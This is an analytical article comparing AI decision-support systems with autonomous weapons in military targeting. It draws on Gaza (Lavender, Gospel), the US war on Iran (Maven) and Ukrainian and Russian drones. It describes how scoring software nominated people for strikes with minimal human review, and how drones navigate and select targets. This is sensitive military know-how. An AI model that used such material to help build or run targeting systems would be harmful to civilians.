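# Are decision-support systems, not killer robots, today's main military AI?

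## What is the claim, and who makes it?

The claim is that the most important military AI today is software that helps people choose targets, rather than weapons that attack on their own. Legal scholars, arms-control researchers and contributors to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) law blog have made versions of this claim since about 2023. Campaigners and newspapers call the weapons killer robots, and states have discussed them in Geneva since 2014. The software, usually called decision support, became widely known only later, after reports that Israel was using it in Gaza and that the armies fighting in Ukraine were using it too.

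### Two kinds of system

A decision-support system is a computer tool that gives people information to help them make decisions. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) divide what these tools do into describing (flagging a relevant item in a mass of data), predicting (where enemy troops will move, say) and recommending, which includes proposing targets. Armies had such tools before the current wave of AI, some of which ran on hand-written rules. Blanchard and Bruun reserve the term AI-enabled decision-support system, or AI-DSS, for those built on current methods such as machine learning and large language models.

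Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* explains that sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar signals, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of object, such as a kind of military vehicle. The person who activates the weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where.

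The ICRC's definition does not require AI. Landmines fit it, and so do some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack. A weapon that only navigates by itself, or locks on to a target that someone has already picked, does not fit. This exclusion affects how to classify the drones in Ukraine.

The two categories are hard to compare because an AI-DSS contains AI by definition, while an autonomous weapon may contain none. Minefields, for example, count as autonomous weapons unless the count is limited to weapons that run on AI. Decision support is also a broad category, which covers supply, maintenance, wargaming and conflict forecasting as well as targeting. The choice of categories can therefore make the claim true or false before anyone looks at a war. The fairest comparison is probably between AI that helps people with targeting and autonomous weapons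 that depend on AI to find their targets.

### Where each one works in the targeting cycle

Armies describe targeting as a cycle, and the details differ from one doctrine to the next. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines, among them those of the US Air Force, NATO and Australia, into four phases:

1. Commanders set the overall goals of the effort.
2. Staff identify targets, draw up target lists and choose the means of attack.
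3. Forces find the person or object and attack.
4. Staff assess what the attack achieved.

In a real operation, the phases overlap and feed back into each other. Autonomous weapons act only in phase 3, where they identify, select and engage targets. Decision-support systems can help in all four phases, though not equally well.

Blanchard and Bruun judge that the use of decision-support systems to set high-level goals in phase 1 is probably still "more of an aspiration than an actuality". But in phase 2, armies reportedly already use software for target nomination, which means proposing a person or object as a target before anyone approves an attack. In one method, the system marks someone as a possible target if the data on their daily habits resemble the data on people already under suspicion. Companies also sell language models for planning attacks. One American start-up has advertised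 a chatbot, supposedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war, that helps choose the munition for a given target.

In phase 3, software can track a target that someone has already chosen. An Israeli system called "Where's Daddy?" reportedly tracks such people through their phones and alerts its operators when one reaches a particular place. In phase 4, software can help estimate the damage.

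The claim is appealing because, although force is used in phase 3, the decision to use it may have taken shape much earlier, when someone added a name to a list. Decision-support systems affect that earlier stage by influencing which targets people see and consider, while autonomous weapons carry out decisions that people have already made in general terms.

Still, software that could serve four phases of the cycle might be used less often than a weapon confined to one, for example if only a few headquarters run the software and the weapon is in action every day. The line between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons is also less firm than a diagram suggests. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence system, which in one mode waits for an operator to engage and in another fires by itself.

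### How the debate moved

Diplomatic work on autonomous weapons began under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The treaty's members then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since. AI was not really the subject at first. The UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns delivered the report that started the talks in April 2013. He was writing about robotics, and the report seldom mentions AI, as Blanchard and Bruun point out.

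A few scholars were studying the earlier steps of targeting well before 2023. In 2018, Merel Ekelhof published an article on how targeting works in practice. Klonowska, in a legal yearbook for 2020, asked whether states must review decision-support software as they review new weapons. In November 2022, the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a centre that studies humanitarian law, held expert workshops on AI in decisions about the use of force. Their report came out in March 2024.

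In January 2023 Boutin and colleagues at the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, issued a statement on governing military AI. On 24 October that year Stewart and Hinds published "Algorithms of war", about AI in military decision-making, on the ICRC's blog. Reporting from Gaza followed on 3 April 2024, when the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published its account of Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. The next day Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey wrote on the law blog Opinio Juris about "the cost of unregulated AI decision-support systems to civilians".

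The ICRC's blog published more on the subject later that year, in a series that included posts by Wen Zhou and Anna Rosalie Greipl on 29 August and by Viveros Álvarez in September. Zhou and Greipl argued in their title that AI should be "supporting humans, not replacing them". In November 2024 Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, at the University of Southern Denmark, published a book-length review of military decision-support systems and the debates about them. SIPRI's comparison followed in June 2025.

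Blanchard and Bruun cite many of these writers together for the warning that reliance on AI-DSS may weaken the human judgement that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires in each particular case. This warning is about the danger of decision-support systems, and it would hold even if autonomous weapons were far more common.

Ekelhof came closer to the popular version in the title of a later chapter, "AI is changing the battlefield, but perhaps not how you think". Even that title only corrects the emphasis, and a title is weak evidence.

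### Does anyone rank the two?

The claim that decision-support systems are the main military AI in use is a statement of fact. It needs some kind of count, or at least a comparison of how much these systems and killer robots are each used and to what effect. A good argument about risk is enough to support a different claim, that decision-support systems deserve more attention than they get, because that is a judgement about priorities. People often treat support for this judgement as evidence for the factual claim.

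The statement that sounds most like the factual version of the claim comes from *Deciding under algorithms* (Geairon, 2026), published on the ICRC's blog on 12 March 2026. Geairon writes that AI-based decision-support systems are now a full part of today's wars. "Beyond the debates on the autonomy of weapons", Geairon adds, "their deployment is now concentrated upstream of the use of force", meaning in the planning of attacks, the choice of targets and the assessment of effects.

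Here, "their" refers to decision-support systems, so Geairon is describing where in the process armies use this software, not claiming that military AI has moved from weapons into planning. It is to be expected that armies use decision support where people make decisions. The post does not compare these systems with the number or use of autonomous weapons.

The post would be weak evidence on quantity in any case. Geairon concedes that the military uses and technical details of these tools "remain largely undocumented publicly", and relies heavily on analogies with civilian software for electricity grids and disaster planning. The post is useful on its main subject, which is how such models change what a commander can foresee, for instance that an attack on an electrical substation would also cut power to hospitals and water pumps.

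It is also one person's view. The blog introduces Geairon as an independent legal researcher, so it would be wrong to attribute the sentence to the Red Cross.

SIPRI does not rank the two systems by use either. Blanchard and Bruun compare the two on characteristics, risks of unintended harm, law and possible policy responses, but not on how often armies use them. Their finding that AI-DSS are "used more broadly across multiple phases" describes the scope of use, not its frequency. They come closest to a ranking when they say that decision-support systems change the human role in targeting in a way that is "in a sense, more complex and wide-ranging", but this concerns the kind of influence the software has on people.

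They say, more modestly, that policymakers increasingly see that military AI involves much more than autonomous weapons, partly because of the reported uses in Gaza and Ukraine. This supports the judgement about priorities quite well.

The ICRC's own position makes it harder to defend the simple claim that decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons, are today's main military AI. Its position paper on autonomous weapons first appeared in October 2025, and an edition with an executive summary was online by March 2026. In the opening sentence, the ICRC calls the deployment of weapons with increasingly autonomous modes or functions "a fact of contemporary conflicts". It says armies typically use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and nearly always with an operator watching who can intervene. But it also reports that the limits on where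 and against what armies use them are loosening, and it counts the rapid integration of AI into targeting among the trends that put existing limits at risk.

The ICRC does not treat autonomous weapons as a distraction from the real problem. It also does not rank them above decision-support systems, because its position paper does not cover those systems. For those, it refers readers to a separate submission it made to the UN Secretary-General in April 2025.

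### Treaties and rules

Negotiators have so far focused mostly on the weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the 18 December 2025 working draft of the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Software that gives an officer a list of names falls outside that wording, however little the officer checks it. The draft never mentions decision-support systems. It includes a request that states reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, and a line on understandable interfaces. Targeting software would have fit naturally in either place, but both provisions apply only to autonomous weapons.

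The 2026 negotiations were still about autonomous weapons. In its August *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep the latest draft as a basis for a treaty and to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. According to a United Nations transcript, the expert group's chair later told delegates that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries backed the text, and described it as a definition of autonomous weapons and a first step towards possible treaty talks.

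Those talks did not follow. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating rules on autonomous weapons at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on Saturday 21 November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the account is not neutral, but it is detailed. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

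States have until 2028 to produce this instrument, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They left open whether any of it will be legally binding, which CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

Neither Løvold nor ABC News reports any provision on decision-support systems in the outcome. But Løvold quotes a reaction from Nicole van Rooijen, who heads the campaign Stop Killer Robots, that refers to "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle". By that usage, targeting software is a kind of autonomous weapon, so it makes no sense to claim that one matters more than the other. The expert group's definition does not allow that usage.

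Outside the CCW the software has had somewhat more room. UN General Assembly Resolution 79/239, of 24 December 2024, deals with AI in the military domain as a whole and asked the Secretary-General to collect views. Among the replies in April 2025 were the ICRC's submission and one from Bode and colleagues specifically on decision-support systems. But when Blanchard and Bruun published their comparison that June, no multilateral forum was dedicated to regulating these systems. They saw three courses open to states:

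- **Add decision-support systems to the talks on autonomous weapons.** Diplomats there have spent a decade on how humans and machines share targeting decisions. But the expert group has mostly avoided making AI part of its definition, which would cut the software off from lessons learned in governing civilian AI. The talks would also have to pick a very narrow set of systems or take on far too many.
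- **Start a separate process.** This could handle surveillance, data collection and human rights as well as the law of war. It would take time and money to set up, and its rules might contradict those on autonomous weapons wherever the two kinds of system overlap.
- **Make no special arrangement.** States would rely on general principles for military AI. That keeps things flexible, but the results would probably be too general to deal with the particular risks.

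Blanchard and Bruun think the similarities and differences between the systems could justify any of the three options, and that the choice will depend on political appetite. But they recommend that states consider whether a dedicated process is needed. Their argument doesn't depend on which technology is more common.

In the United States, the House of Representatives' draft of the 2027 defense bill would extend Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, to planning and target development. In SIPRI's scheme, these activities fall largely in phase 2, before anyone has fired anything. Congress was still working on the bill in early December 2026.

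## What is the evidence from Gaza, Iran and Ukraine?

Nobody seems to have published how many attacks in Gaza, Iran or Ukraine began with a target proposed by software. The public evidence is mostly testimony. For Gaza, it comes from Israeli army spokesmen and anonymous Israeli soldiers, for Iran from a Pentagon official, and for Ukraine from developers, ministers and a company's chief executive.

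### Gaza

Israel was working on faster target nomination well before the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts who built up a "bank" of targets so that the army would not run short in a war. Aviv Kochavi, the chief of staff who created the directorate in 2019, later said that with AI the army was finding as many targets in a month as it once had in a year. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) collects several such statements. Israeli officers called the May 2021 fighting in Gaza "the first AI war", referring to decision support rather than weapons.

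One of the systems the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used in 2021 was Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which deals with buildings and other physical objects. According to a statement dated 18 June 2024 (IDF, 2024), it combines data from many separate databases and suggests to an intelligence analyst which objects are more likely to be linked to an armed group. The analyst is then supposed to examine the suggestion, and an authorised officer has to approve the target.

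Lavender deals with people. The fullest account of it is Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, the +972 article, which draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, the process in the first weeks of the war went like this:

1. Engineers gave the software data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it learned which characteristics they shared. A book by the commander of the intelligence unit 8200 gives examples for a system of this kind, such as changing phones every few months or being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant.
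2. The software rated almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.
3. Officers set a threshold, and anyone above it became a potential target.
4. An officer checked that the person was a man. The armed groups have no women fighters, so the army assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake.
5. Someone entered the name in a tracking program such as Where's Daddy?, which alerted an officer when the person came home.
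6. If the expected number of civilian deaths was within the limit, the air force bombed the house, usually with an unguided bomb.

The six officers are anonymous, and Fortune (2024) noted the next day that it could not verify their accounts. The number of officers supporting each of the main figures also varies.

| Reported figure | Who says so |
|---|---|
| 37,000 people marked at the peak | Four officers |
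| 10 percent of them marked wrongly | Officers describing an internal army check of several hundred names |
| 20 seconds to review one target | One officer, about his own work |
| Up to 15 or up to 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior militant | Two officers, who gave different numbers |

The first figure kept changing because, according to the officer whom Abraham calls B., it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". On days without enough targets, officers lowered the threshold. When they used a broader definition, the software also flagged police officers and civil defence workers.

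If the 10 percent error rate is right, 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. A post for the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, also concludes that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians. The exact number is unreliable. If the "several hundred" names checked were 300, sampling error alone would give a range of about 2,400 to 5,000. Lowering the threshold adds people with weaker ratings, so the error rate was probably higher when the list was longest. The rate also depends on who counts as an operative, since a looser definition makes the software look more accurate without taking anyone off the list. Not everyone wrongly marked was necessarily killed. The check apparently covered only whether a person belonged to Hamas, so it would have missed what B. described as the most common mistake, in which a militant had given his phone to a son or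 brother and the army bombed that person instead.

Officers spent the 20 seconds checking that the target was male. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The allowance for civilian deaths was the maximum for each strike, not an average, and B. said it fell to five after the first week before rising again. Officers said that on several occasions the army authorised attacks on senior commanders that were expected to kill more than 100 civilians.

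It is unclear how long this lasted, because the accounts are hard to reconcile. Abraham reports that the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. But one officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two, and that the army stopped mainly to save bombs. Another said that it took a few weeks for the tracking lists to grow to include everyone Lavender had marked. The officers said that by April 2024 the army was no longer mass-producing junior targets to bomb in their homes, so the best-known case of AI target nomination is mainly evidence about the autumn of 2023.

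The IDF rejects most of the story. It told +972 that its tools only assist officers, that an analyst examines each target independently, and that there is no such kill list. In its June 2024 statement, the IDF calls it "completely false" that Gospel and Lavender select targets autonomously. It describes Lavender as "a general-purpose database" that organises existing intelligence, and says analysts may not rely solely on a person's presence in it. It also says an operational commander decides whether to strike after assessing the expected civilian harm from that attack. The IDF last updated this page on 19 October 2026, so some wording may be newer than 2024.

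The accounts differ partly because the IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did during a few frantic weeks, and an army can ignore its own rules. Both sides agree that the software exists, that it flags possible targets and that a human approves each one.

The official description of Lavender as a database doesn't mention rating individuals, but there is evidence of such ratings from outside the group of six. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that learns from lists of known militants and finds people who resemble them. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", he said, adding that people make the final decisions. Abraham treats the lecture as a hint at systems like Lavender. The lecture makes it quite credible that such a scoring system exists, but it doesn't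 confirm the 20-second reviews or the civilian allowances, which rest on anonymous testimony.

Later reporting added some support. In September 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools used in Gaza, including Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy?, and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. That December, the *Washington Post* reported that senior Israeli officers had argued over whether the software's recommendations got enough scrutiny, according to *The Jerusalem Post*'s summary. The army replied that the tools had "minimised collateral damage" and that an officer must sign off on any recommendation, the *NZ Herald* reported.

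The largest body of new testimony came in September 2026 with the documentary *NAZA*, whose title is the Israeli army's acronym for collateral damage. The directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), say they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The film adds witnesses but is not independent confirmation, because Abraham also wrote the Lavender article, and he and Szor had already published some of the testimony in earlier reports.

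The army's replies to the 'NAZA' film are hard to reconcile. On 11 September 2026 the IDF objected that nobody could verify who the witnesses were, or even whether they had served. Two weeks later a military official told journalists that targeting has seven stages and that the interviewees had all worked in the first and had no access to the rest, according to i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026). That reply seems to concede that they did serve. If the official is right, they were well placed to describe how the army nominated targets, but not how commanders weighed civilian harm. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, reported a longer rebuttal in which the army again denied letting AI select targets.

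None of this shows how much of the bombing began with software. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion piece for +972, that AI ended a shortage of targets. About two days into the war, the chief of staff reportedly told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets and that the army did not have the 5,000 the prime minister wanted. The army said it had attacked 15,000 by 10 November, day 35 of the war, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014.

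The numbers fit this argument but don't establish it. The bombing averaged 750 targets a day over the first two days and about 430 over the first 35, so it was fastest before the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists. Perhaps Gospel had helped to fill the target bank beforehand, and Lavender kept the attacks going once the bank ran low. But the army had also stopped reserving attacks on people in their homes for senior commanders, and after 7 October it extended them to every member of Hamas's armed wing. That change would have made the target list much longer whatever method the army used. Figures on deaths don't separate the effect of the software from that of the policy either. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* draws on a classified database whose existence the army confirmed, but its percentage is for the war as a whole,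 not for targets that software proposed.

### Iran

In written testimony to a House subcommittee on 14 May 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the use of AI in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran that February. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, writes that Maven Smart System and a companion called War Data Platform "enabled U.S. forces to strike upwards of 13,000 targets" in just weeks. Maven has more than 50,000 users, from troops in the field to the president.

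Maven is the US military's main AI-enabled platform for combining intelligence and managing targets. It started in 2017 as a way to search drone video, which analysts had been watching for up to sixteen hours a day. By 2024, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues, it took in satellite images, drone footage, infrared readings and location data, and used computer-vision models to search for objects of interest. It showed the results on a map-like display, with yellow boxes around potential targets such as ships and bases, and blue boxes around places that forces must not strike. Officers then decided what to do, including whether to attack.

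In February 2024 the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said Maven had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Stanley's figure is about 150 times larger. The comparison is rough, because one figure counts strikes and the other counts targets, and because finding a target is a much more specific job than enabling a strike.

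"Enabled" could mean almost anything from proposing a target to organizing the records of a strike. Stanley describes Maven as a shared display on which hundreds of people can work at once. A bunker that analysts had identified by hand years earlier would presumably count among the 13,000 if staff used Maven to schedule the attack on it. War Data Platform is even further from choosing targets, since the data it contributed included logistics and personnel. Stanley does not say how many targets the software found first, how many of its suggestions officers rejected, or how many strikes would have gone ahead without it. The figure is good evidence that the US military ran a very large air campaign through decision-support software, but not evidence that AI chose 13,000 targets.

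The claims about speed are less precise. Stanley says in one place that the systems compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and on the next page that they cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region "from weeks to hours". Going from one day to one second is a factor of 86,400, while going from one week to one hour is a factor of 168. The two phrases may refer to different tasks, such as passing on a single target and coordinating a whole plan, but Stanley defines neither and gives no measurements. His office is also responsible for Maven, and he was telling Congress that the question was now how to extend it to over three million users, not whether it works.

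Congress was poorly placed to check. In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, an article from the early weeks of the war, the Republican chair of the Armed Services Committee, Mike Rogers, said he lacked the detail to know whether a person always approved strikes. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted "a lot more information". Another member, Rob Wittman, was confident that a human always decides. NOTUS also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the military had paired Maven with a model from the AI company Anthropic to plan thousands of bombings, which would be the first use of such a model in a major American war. The Pentagon did not respond to NOTUS's questions about AI in the strikes.

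Israel used its own systems in the same war. In Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*, Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands the army's Matzpen unit, says the change was that "everyone is holding the same system with the same data", from headquarters to the soldier, the pilot and the ship. Bashi is describing coordination, as Stanley mostly does. This use is less dramatic than Lavender's, but it may well be more common.

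### Ukraine

Reporters have written much more about drones in Ukraine than about decision-support software. Nadibaidze and colleagues reviewed the evidence in September 2024 and found little detailed public information on either side's use of AI decision support. They warned that they could not independently verify the accounts. The usage figures they found mostly date from the first two years of the full-scale war, so they are weak evidence of use in late 2026.

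The Ukrainian systems do somewhat different jobs:

- **Delta**, which the defence ministry built with NATO partners, gives commanders maps and information in real time. They combine these with other intelligence to decide where and how to attack. The government formally adopted it in February 2023, but Nadibaidze and colleagues could not establish how often the army used it or with what results.
- **Palantir's tools** come from the American company that also develops Maven. One of them, MetaConstellation, brings together data from commercial satellites, heat sensors and drones, and a user can ask to see a particular place at a particular time.
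- **Kropyva** is an Android app for artillery, which volunteers started in 2014. A scout enters the coordinates of a target, the app sends them to the nearest battery, and it helps the gunners with the ballistic calculations.
- **GIS Arta** shares the locations of Russian forces in real time, using satellite, radio and other sources.
- **Griselda** collects intelligence from satellites, drones, social media and hacked databases. In October 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, said that information took 28 seconds to get through the system.

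The strongest claim for any of these systems came from Palantir's chief executive, Alexander Karp, who said in early 2023 that the company's software was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". Karp was promoting a product, and "responsible for" is as vague as Stanley's "enabled". Ukrainian forces also used Palantir's software to clear mines and collect evidence of war crimes, so the number of users would not show how many people were choosing targets.

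The best usage figure is for Kropyva, which 90 to 95 percent of Ukrainian gunners used, according to Ukrainian press reports from 2022. If that is even roughly right, decision-support software had become ordinary equipment for Ukrainian artillery within a year of the invasion. But software doesn't need machine learning to calculate where a shell will land or send coordinates to the nearest gun. Some experts call systems like Kropyva and GIS Arta "traditional software", and Nadibaidze and colleagues could not tell whether they contain any AI. Kropyva may therefore not count as an AI-DSS under SIPRI's definition, and its wide use is much better evidence about software in war than about AI.

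There is even less evidence for Russia. State media and manufacturers have advertised automated command systems, including one called Acacia-E that supposedly tracks up to 2,000 air targets at once, but it is unclear whether the army intends to use it or is able to. There is better evidence for Bylina, an electronic warfare system. It reportedly analyses radar and radio signals and decides how to jam them, sometimes without an operator, but this does not involve choosing whom to bomb.

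Stanley's testimony on Ukraine is more recent, but it covers only the American side. He lists a registry that coordinates weapons deliveries, training and logistics for Ukraine, and a shared online workspace where the United States, NATO and the European Union organise their assistance. Neither is a targeting tool. His example of what the Pentagon should copy from the war itself is the millions of cheap drones that Ukraine now builds each year.

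## Are autonomous weapons still rare?

Autonomous weapons are not rare if we count those that work without AI, which many armed forces have used for decades. Drones that use AI to pick their own targets are much newer. They still seemed to be experimental in mid-2026, and most of the evidence that they are spreading comes from Ukrainian officials and analysts. These drones are the best argument against the claim that decision support is the main military use of AI.

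### Autonomous weapons without AI

Many warships carry close-in weapon systems, guns that track an incoming missile by radar and shoot it down within seconds. Some tanks carry active protection systems, which do much the same against rockets. The ICRC counts both as weapons that are autonomous or have autonomous modes.

Few of these weapons need AI. In its answers to common questions about military AI, the ICRC says that air defences can be autonomous weapons, but "generally use simple, rule-based software rather than AI". For example, a ship's air defence system might fire at anything that approaches above a certain speed, which requires radar and simple calculations but no training data.

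A navy could therefore own hundreds of autonomous weapons, none of which use AI. Mines also work without AI, and the ICRC notes that armies have used them with far fewer precautions than air defences, causing terrible harm to civilians.

The ICRC says armies currently use autonomous weapons mostly against military objects and away from civilians. That description fits ships' guns well, but not a drone over a city.

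### The steps of drone autonomy

Strike drones differ in how much of the attack they carry out by themselves:

1. **Remote piloting.** A pilot watches the drone's video and steers it into the target. Jamming can cut the radio link, and so can a hill.
2. **Terminal guidance.** The operator picks a target on the screen, and software steers the drone through the last part of the flight, even if the target moves or the link fails.
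3. **Target choice.** The drone searches an area for the kinds of object its software can recognise, and attacks one without asking anybody.

Under the ICRC's definition, a drone is an autonomous weapon only if it chooses its own targets. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's long-range weapons, describes a stage between terminal guidance and target choice, in which the software finds and classifies possible targets and the operator only confirms one. According to the study, full autonomy is then one step away and requires no new hardware or software. If that is right, two drones with identical parts could belong to different categories because of one setting, and an investigator with only the wreckage might struggle to tell which one was autonomous.

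A drone can navigate on its own without choosing its own target. With a camera, it can find its way without satellite signals by comparing the ground below with stored images. American Tomahawk missiles did this in the 1980s, flying to places that people had chosen. The unit that does this in Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile weighs about 20 kilograms, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, while a modern version can run on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer the size of a credit card.

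Russia uses a module of this kind, called Susanin, in its small Molniya drones and in the Geran-4 and Geran-5, the jet-powered successors to its Shahed-type drones. The module is good evidence that both Geran models can navigate when Ukraine jams satellite signals, but not that they choose what to hit.

The guidance modules that Ukrainian companies sell mostly provide terminal guidance. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) is an interview about where drone autonomy is heading with the communications director of one seller, The Fourth Law. The headline means roughly that autonomy is unstoppable, and his company gains if armies believe that.

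The same article describes the Bumblebee, a drone that Ukraine's Khartiia brigade gets from Swift Beat, a company owned by former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Soldiers in the brigade say its software can recognise a particular target from a large database, lock on and guide the drone to impact, with or without a pilot. "Without a pilot" could mean that the drone continues after losing contact with someone who had already picked the target, or that no person picked it. The Bumblebee therefore does at least terminal guidance and may be able to choose targets.

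Russia's V2U drone is easier to classify as an autonomous weapon, at least as described. Ukrainian military intelligence has said since 2025 that it uses AI to search for and select targets. This account comes from one side in the war, and it describes the drone's capabilities but doesn't establish how often they are used.

Ukraine may have been the first country to kill soldiers with autonomous weapons. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026, repeats what the drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist*. He said that about two years earlier, ten quadcopters with no link to an operator flew at Russian positions near Bakhmut, programmed to attack anything they detected. Pilots later checked the area with other drones and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck, by his account. UNITED24 Media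 calls his statements the only evidence that such weapons have killed soldiers. Kokhanovskyy is a senior figure in the Ukrainian arms industry, so he isn't a neutral witness.

UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine's defence ministry currently prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stage. But former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. The ministry may exempt tests from the rule.

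### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. A *New York Times* investigation published on 24 August concluded that the drone had been choosing its own target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) explain how the investigation reached that conclusion.

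Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators had examined the wreckage of this drone and other Molniyas that struck the city. They relied on three kinds of evidence, some stronger than others.

The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none transmitting radio signals. This is strong evidence that nobody was steering them, but it doesn't show that they chose their own targets. A Tomahawk missile also flies without anyone steering it, to a target that people have chosen.

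The drones contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars and is popular in robotics. Nvidia confirmed the make from the newspaper's photographs. The Jetson is powerful enough to recognise objects in video, so the drones could have been autonomous, but its presence doesn't prove they were. In August, Ukrainian intelligence found the same module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom.

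The most important evidence was on the drone's computer, which the Russians had not encrypted. Investigators found terrain images, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code showing which kinds of object it could recognise and attack, reportedly including propane tanks. Of this evidence, only the code distinguishes a drone that picks targets from one that flies to a set of coordinates, and the public knows about it only through the Ukrainian experts who read it.

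The investigators reconstructed the attack from all this. An operator had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. As the drone approached, its software was to look for a propane tank and dive at it. The drone failed to get around a building next to the station and blew up there.

Meduza and Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, both described the drone as "fully autonomous". That is accurate for the last part of the flight, but a person had chosen the petrol station, and the software only had to choose an object within it. That task is much narrower than choosing a target anywhere in a city. The drone would still meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, because the operator did not know exactly which object it would strike.

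The reporters saw the wreckage of two other Molniyas, both with the Nvidia module, but the remains of the one that killed the three people do not appear in their article. All the technical findings come from one side in the war. The evidence that these Molniyas could choose between objects is fairly strong, but there is weaker evidence of what this particular drone was doing in its last seconds, especially as it never reached a tank.

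Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called it the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians.

### The attacks on Kyiv

The reports from Kyiv in December are more alarming but less precise. Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in her newsletter, *Ukraine Drone Brief*, that Russia struck the city on 2 December with drones that "use an autonomous guidance system". Skuratov (2026), in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, summarises a *Financial Times* report that Russia increasingly uses AI target detection over Kyiv to get around jamming. According to this summary, a jet-powered drone hit a car park beside the National Opera on 2 December, burning more than ten cars and damaging the German embassy building opposite. On 3 December another hit a shopping centre and killed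 at least four people, and a further drone killed one person in a block of flats.

"Autonomous guidance" could refer to navigation without satellites, terminal guidance or target choice. Kryzhanivska writes that only "some designs" can find, select and strike targets without an operator, and does not say that those designs flew on 2 December. She also cites the analyst Ivan Luzghin, who counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours. Luzghin believes that Russia is using the city to test AI-driven terminal guidance, which is different from target choice. Neither Kryzhanivska nor Skuratov cites any wreckage from that day, so the case is weaker than the one from Zaporizhzhia.

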